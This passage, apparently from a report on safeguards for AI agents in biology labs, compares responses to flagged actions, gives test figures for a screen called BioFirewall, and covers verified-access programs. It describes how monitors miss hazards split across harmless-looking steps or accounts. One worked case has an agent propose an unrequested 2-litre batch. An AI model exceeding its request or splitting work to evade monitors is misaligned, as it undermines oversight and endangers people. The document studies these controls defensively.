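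Sorting flags also saves reviewers' time. If nine in ten flags are level 0 or 1 and don't need human review before the work continues, reviewing the rest at 10 minutes each takes about 80 hours per 100,000 actions, compared with 800 hours for reviewing every flag. If the software wrongly rated a serious hazard as level 1, the work would continue without review, so someone should regularly check a random sample of the low-rated flags.

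### The responses side by side

| Response | Burden on legitimate work | Residual risk | Best use | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log and continue | A few minutes of review | High if the irreversible step comes before the review | Minor hazards and slow steps | Nobody reads the flag in time |
| Simulation or sandbox | Usually minutes, plus the work of building the model | Low for faults in the model, unchanged for the rest | Spills, collisions and overheating | The simulation leaves out the hazard |
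| Fallback model | Worse answers, especially on long projects | Depends on the weaker model's abilities and safeguards | Dual-use questions with a moderate possible loss | The weaker model still helps, or makes a new mistake |
| Approved plan | An hour or more of review, plus amendments | Depends on the reviewer and on how tight the limits are | Long projects with measurable limits | The reviewer misses the danger or approves a vague plan |
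| Hold | Waiting, and sometimes spoiled materials | As low as the check during the hold can make it | The last safe point before an irreversible step | The hold ends before anyone has looked |
| Hard block | Loss of the step and perhaps the project | Lowest for physical actions, higher for information available elsewhere | Credible flags about severe harm | A false positive stops harmless research |

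The choice of response also depends on a laboratory's resources. A laboratory with a reviewer always on duty can use short holds freely, but a small group that works office hours might benefit more from a good simulator and from approving plans before the weekend.

### How BioFirewall routes a plan

*BioFirewall* applies a similar rule to agents that plan changes to the human genome. The screen discards the text around a plan and examines the genetic material to insert, its location in the genome, the type of edit, whether children could inherit the change, and its scale. It then allows the plan, flags it for review, refuses it, or gives a partial response limited to general background. A separate check sends the partial response to full review if it contains anything a person could act on, such as protocol steps.

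When the screen flags a plan, it releases the plan with a review if the user is verified and holds it if the user is not. If it allows a plan but has low confidence in that decision, it moves the plan up one level. No access tier overrides a refusal. Each decision produces a signed record, and in the developers' reference setup, the agent cannot submit a synthesis order without a valid record of approval.

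To test how well software could recognise dangerous genetic material, the developers collected 482 harmless stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. Their best classifier caught 72 percent of the stand-ins, though the confidence interval runs from 43 to 89 percent, and wrongly flagged four benign sequences, or 1.1 percent. A method that looks for similarity to known sequences caught 21 percent at the same false-positive rate. The released screen uses a simpler method than the classifier. At the classifier's rates, if 1 sequence in 1,000 were hazardous, only about 6 percent of flagged sequences would be hazardous.

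General language models were less useful on the same sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed every stand-in. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to assess 76 percent of the stand-ins and 7 percent of the benign sequences. Those refusals are some evidence of hazard, but they don't show that the model analysed the sequence. A router should record "declined to answer" separately from "judged hazardous", because the two results warrant different levels of confidence.

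The evidence on false refusals is weaker than it first appears. The upper limit of about 1 percent on the false refusal rate for *BioFirewall* assumes that the 288 legitimate plans in its test were independent. But 280 of them came from one template and differed only in the name of a gene. If only the three templates are treated as independent, the upper limit is 63 percent. A laboratory with different kinds of projects would have to measure its own rate.

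The screen's confidence ratings show that the cut-off for review matters at least as much as the principle of sending low-confidence predictions to review. The screen was right in all 248 high-confidence cases, 69 percent of 490 moderate-confidence cases and one of 10 low-confidence cases. Reviewing only the low-confidence group would therefore catch nine of about 161 mistakes. Catching the rest would mean reviewing the moderate group as well, which would bring the total to two-thirds of all decisions.

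*BioFirewall* is also only as reliable as the plan it receives. The developers did not test the software that turns a scientist's request into a structured plan, and the screen cannot control what a laboratory does after approval. Only the rating of a change's location has been compared with biological outcomes. In data from mice, that rating was modestly able to pick out genes linked to tumours, scoring 0.605 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

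### Three cases

Suppose a cosmetics company has an agent look after mouse skin cells. Every three days, the agent moves some of the cells to a fresh dish and tests them for bacterial contamination. The test involves growing any bacteria present, and the monitor flags the agent's script because it mentions infection and bacterial growth.

The worst plausible outcome is a spoiled dish, so the severity is level 1 at most. A second check does not confirm the flag, the company has run the same protocol dozens of times, and the cells will become overcrowded if nobody moves them within a day or so. The rule is to log the flag and continue. A hold could change how the cells respond to the next skin cream, and a block could kill them.

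The same false alarm would recur about 122 times a year. Reviewing it for three minutes each time would take around six hours, so it's worth spending an hour on a standing plan that names the cells, the materials and the test. Keeping the bacteria and growing more of them would fall outside the plan and need a new rating.

In the second case, a food company asks an agent to find the best conditions for making a dye in 1-millilitre vials. The agent finds them, then proposes a 2-litre batch that nobody requested. The batch has 2,000 times the volume, but a vessel of the same shape has only about 159 times the surface. Each millilitre therefore has about a thirteenth as much surface to lose heat through, so a mixture that stays cool in a vial could overheat.

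This is a level 2 hazard. Software can compare two numbers to confirm that the agent has exceeded the requested volume, but that does not prove the larger batch is dangerous. The robot will start in 20 minutes, so the hold has to begin before the first transfer. The user's credentials do not help here because the user did not choose the larger batch.

The simplest solution is to refuse the batch and let the agent continue at 1 millilitre, which still gives the company everything it asked for. If the company wants more dye, a simulation can estimate the heat and a chemist can approve a new plan. That plan might start at 20 millilitres, set a temperature limit and require another approval before each large increase. A fallback model would be a poor choice because it might be worse at analysing the heating problem than the original agent.

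The third case is a computational step that would design something dangerous. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model and it produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. If an agent on a legitimate medical project proposes a design run that could produce such results, the severity is level 3. The irreversible step may come as soon as the run finishes and the agent or the user can read the file.

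Logging would come too late, and a sandbox would still produce the file. If the flag is credible, the laboratory should block the run before it starts. If it is doubtful, the software should hold the run while someone independent of the project reviews the request, and cancel it if nobody does so in time. The project can often continue another way, such as by analysing published data on the intended medicine or asking a narrower question that would not produce the dangerous property. If the team believes the classification is wrong, it should raise this with the institution's biosafety staff, because the agent should have no authority to negotiate its own exception.

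### Combinations that work and combinations that don't

For physical steps such as the larger dye batch, a hold works well with a simulation and a human review. The hold stops the robot in a safe state, the simulation runs within minutes, and the reviewer receives the result along with the reason for the flag. The hold lasts until the reviewer makes a decision. Running the simulation first keeps the reviewer from wasting time on a plan that would fail for an obvious mechanical reason.

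Suppose the simulation misses 20 percent of physical hazards, and the reviewer misses 20 percent of both physical hazards and dangerous information. If their misses are independent, only 4 percent of physical hazards pass both checks. The simulation does not detect dangerous information, so 20 percent of those hazards pass. If the two types are equally common, the combination misses 12 percent overall, compared with 20 percent for the reviewer alone.

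That benefit disappears if a successful simulation makes the reviewer careless. If the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, 12 percent of physical hazards and 60 percent of information hazards pass both checks. The average is 36 percent, which is worse than the 20 percent that would pass the reviewer alone. The reviewer's screen should therefore list what the simulation did not check, such as toxicity or the purpose of the work, rather than only showing that the protocol passed.

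An approved plan keeps the agent within agreed limits without repeated questions, and a log complements it by letting a reviewer notice when a series of permitted steps is leading to an unexpected result. A fallback model can be useful during a hold if it works only on parts of the project that the flag does not affect, such as formatting earlier results.

People are likely to stay involved even in highly automated laboratories. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. One unnamed person familiar with the lab said the company wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention, but an Anthropic spokesperson described human oversight and involvement as essential for safety.

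### Hazards split into minor steps

A routing rule that rates each action separately will miss a hazard that arises only from a combination of harmless-looking steps. If every step is accurately rated at level 0 or 1, none reaches the threshold for a hold.

One remedy is to combine the scores. *BioFirewall* does this for the hazard signals within a plan, using the formula 1 − ∏(1 − rᵢ), where each rᵢ is the strength of one signal. Adding a signal can raise the total but never lower it. Suppose a laboratory used the same formula across steps, with a review threshold of 0.3. A step scoring 0.1 would pass alone, but the fourth such step would bring the total to 0.34 and trigger a review.

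Long harmless projects would also reach the threshold. Fifty steps that score just 0.01 each give a combined score of 0.39. Accumulating suspicion this way penalises a project for its length, so the monitor also has to check whether the steps together form something hazardous. SciTrace's verifier does this by reading the history of tool calls.

*BioFirewall* includes a session monitor that reconstructs a plan from separate calls. In a test, it caught all 120 split plans, but the developers had designed those plans to exercise the monitor's two detection methods. The test therefore confirms that the methods work as intended, but it doesn't show how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar split. The monitor raised no false alarms in the main run, but with some other random settings it wrongly flagged 1 in 60 harmless sequences from one of the two categories.

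A plan split across different accounts, AI companies or laboratories is harder to detect, because no single log contains all the steps. Limits on total quantities can help within one laboratory, and so can checks by suppliers. Verified identities help an AI company connect sessions from the same organisation, but don't give it access to another company's records.

### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

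AI companies have begun to vet biologists in advance so that monitors can be less restrictive during their work. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Verification can therefore change which model a biologist uses and when a safeguard intervenes. For unverified users, Fable 5 sends dual-use requests to its fallback. Anthropic's short description does not list what stays blocked for verified users.

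OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a program for organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. Permitted uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but each customer may do only the work in its approved application. The program covers OpenAI's mainline models. Organisations that need the company's most capable biology models must apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind.

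The form describes permitted uses but not how the models' answers change. OpenAI's related page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is more specific about a scheme for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Under this scheme, the models can answer in more detail in dual-use areas but still block content associated with weaponization or other acute risks, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

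Both companies relax safeguards for dual-use work, but Anthropic's program also offers a stronger model, while OpenAI handles its most capable biology models separately. In describing who is eligible, Anthropic refers to professionals, and OpenAI asks for detailed evidence of how an organisation governs itself.

The evidence OpenAI requests from applicants could exclude small laboratories. It asks them to attest to misconduct policies, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. Its examples of controls include regular access reviews and separation of duties for people with special privileges. A university probably has staff for this already. A two-person company might have to name one founder to oversee the other's access, and would also have to accept financial liability to third parties if someone used its access in breach of the terms.

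Such a laboratory could be doing safe work and still be blocked more often than a large competitor. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but lower prices would not solve this problem, because a laboratory doing dual-use work would still need to be verified.

However, one argument for the requirements is that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, as Chan and colleagues warn, and a small laboratory may have nobody independent to notice. A university, a shared laboratory or a professional body could provide that oversight for several small groups. The AI company could also verify a single project with narrow limits instead of judging the whole organisation. Either approach would take work but would let a small laboratory qualify on the safety of its project.

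### Measures against accounts

Flags can also affect a user's future access. Besides blocking responses, OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated attempts at misuse. Under the terms of its biology program, it can also demand more documents, attach new conditions, suspend access or terminate it without a refund. The terms do not set a fixed sequence, so OpenAI can go straight to termination if it considers that necessary. The terms also require customers to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

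Escalation makes sense against someone who keeps rephrasing a dangerous request, because blocking each attempt separately lets them keep trying until one works. But the penalty should depend on confirmed misuse, not on the number of flags. At a false-flag rate of 4.7 percent, a harmless agent gets three flags in about 64 steps on average. A rule that suspended an account after three flags would soon shut out most laboratories that use agents heavily.

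The company should also separate the user's conduct from the agent's. In the dye example, the agent chose the larger batch, so counting that flag against the food company would punish it for the agent's decision. Suspending an account can stop all its projects at once, including experiments already running. Unless the harm is imminent, the company should give the laboratory time to bring its equipment to a safe state, or the laboratory should have local software that can do so without the model.

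### Absolute prohibitions

There is a strong argument against any graduated response to work intended to cause mass casualties. Every graduated response lets some harm through, and no saving in research time could justify even a small chance of such a catastrophe. Negotiating a plan could also teach a malicious user what the monitor flags. The access schemes already set this limit. OpenAI still blocks weaponization even for trusted institutions, and *BioFirewall* lets no user override a refusal.

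Anthropic says the threat is more than theoretical, citing a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence community that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. In September 2026, Anthropic also said it had found examples where its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons. The Korea Times reported that this claim met some skepticism.

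How much current models would help is less clear. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virus research. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, however, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. These results suggest that banning dangerous designs is more urgent than banning basic laboratory help, although the models in the first study are now old.

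It is hard to decide where the prohibition should end. A ban on any work that might contribute to a weapon would cover a great deal of medicine. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A broad ban is easy to apply but, like Fable 5's block on biology at launch, it brings back the false positives that graduated responses are meant to make tolerable.

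Even a narrow prohibition produces false positives, because the monitor still has to detect the prohibited work. Suppose that 1 action in a million is prohibited and that the monitor misclassifies 1 in 1,000 harmless actions as prohibited. It would block about 1,000 harmless actions for each prohibited one it blocked.

A laboratory can limit this damage by defining the prohibition by aim or output, such as a weapon design, and leaving broad subjects like virology to the routing rule. It also needs an appeals process. A qualified person outside the project could decide that the monitor has misclassified a vaccine experiment and return it to the ordinary rule, but could not approve work that does fall within the prohibition, however respected the laboratory.
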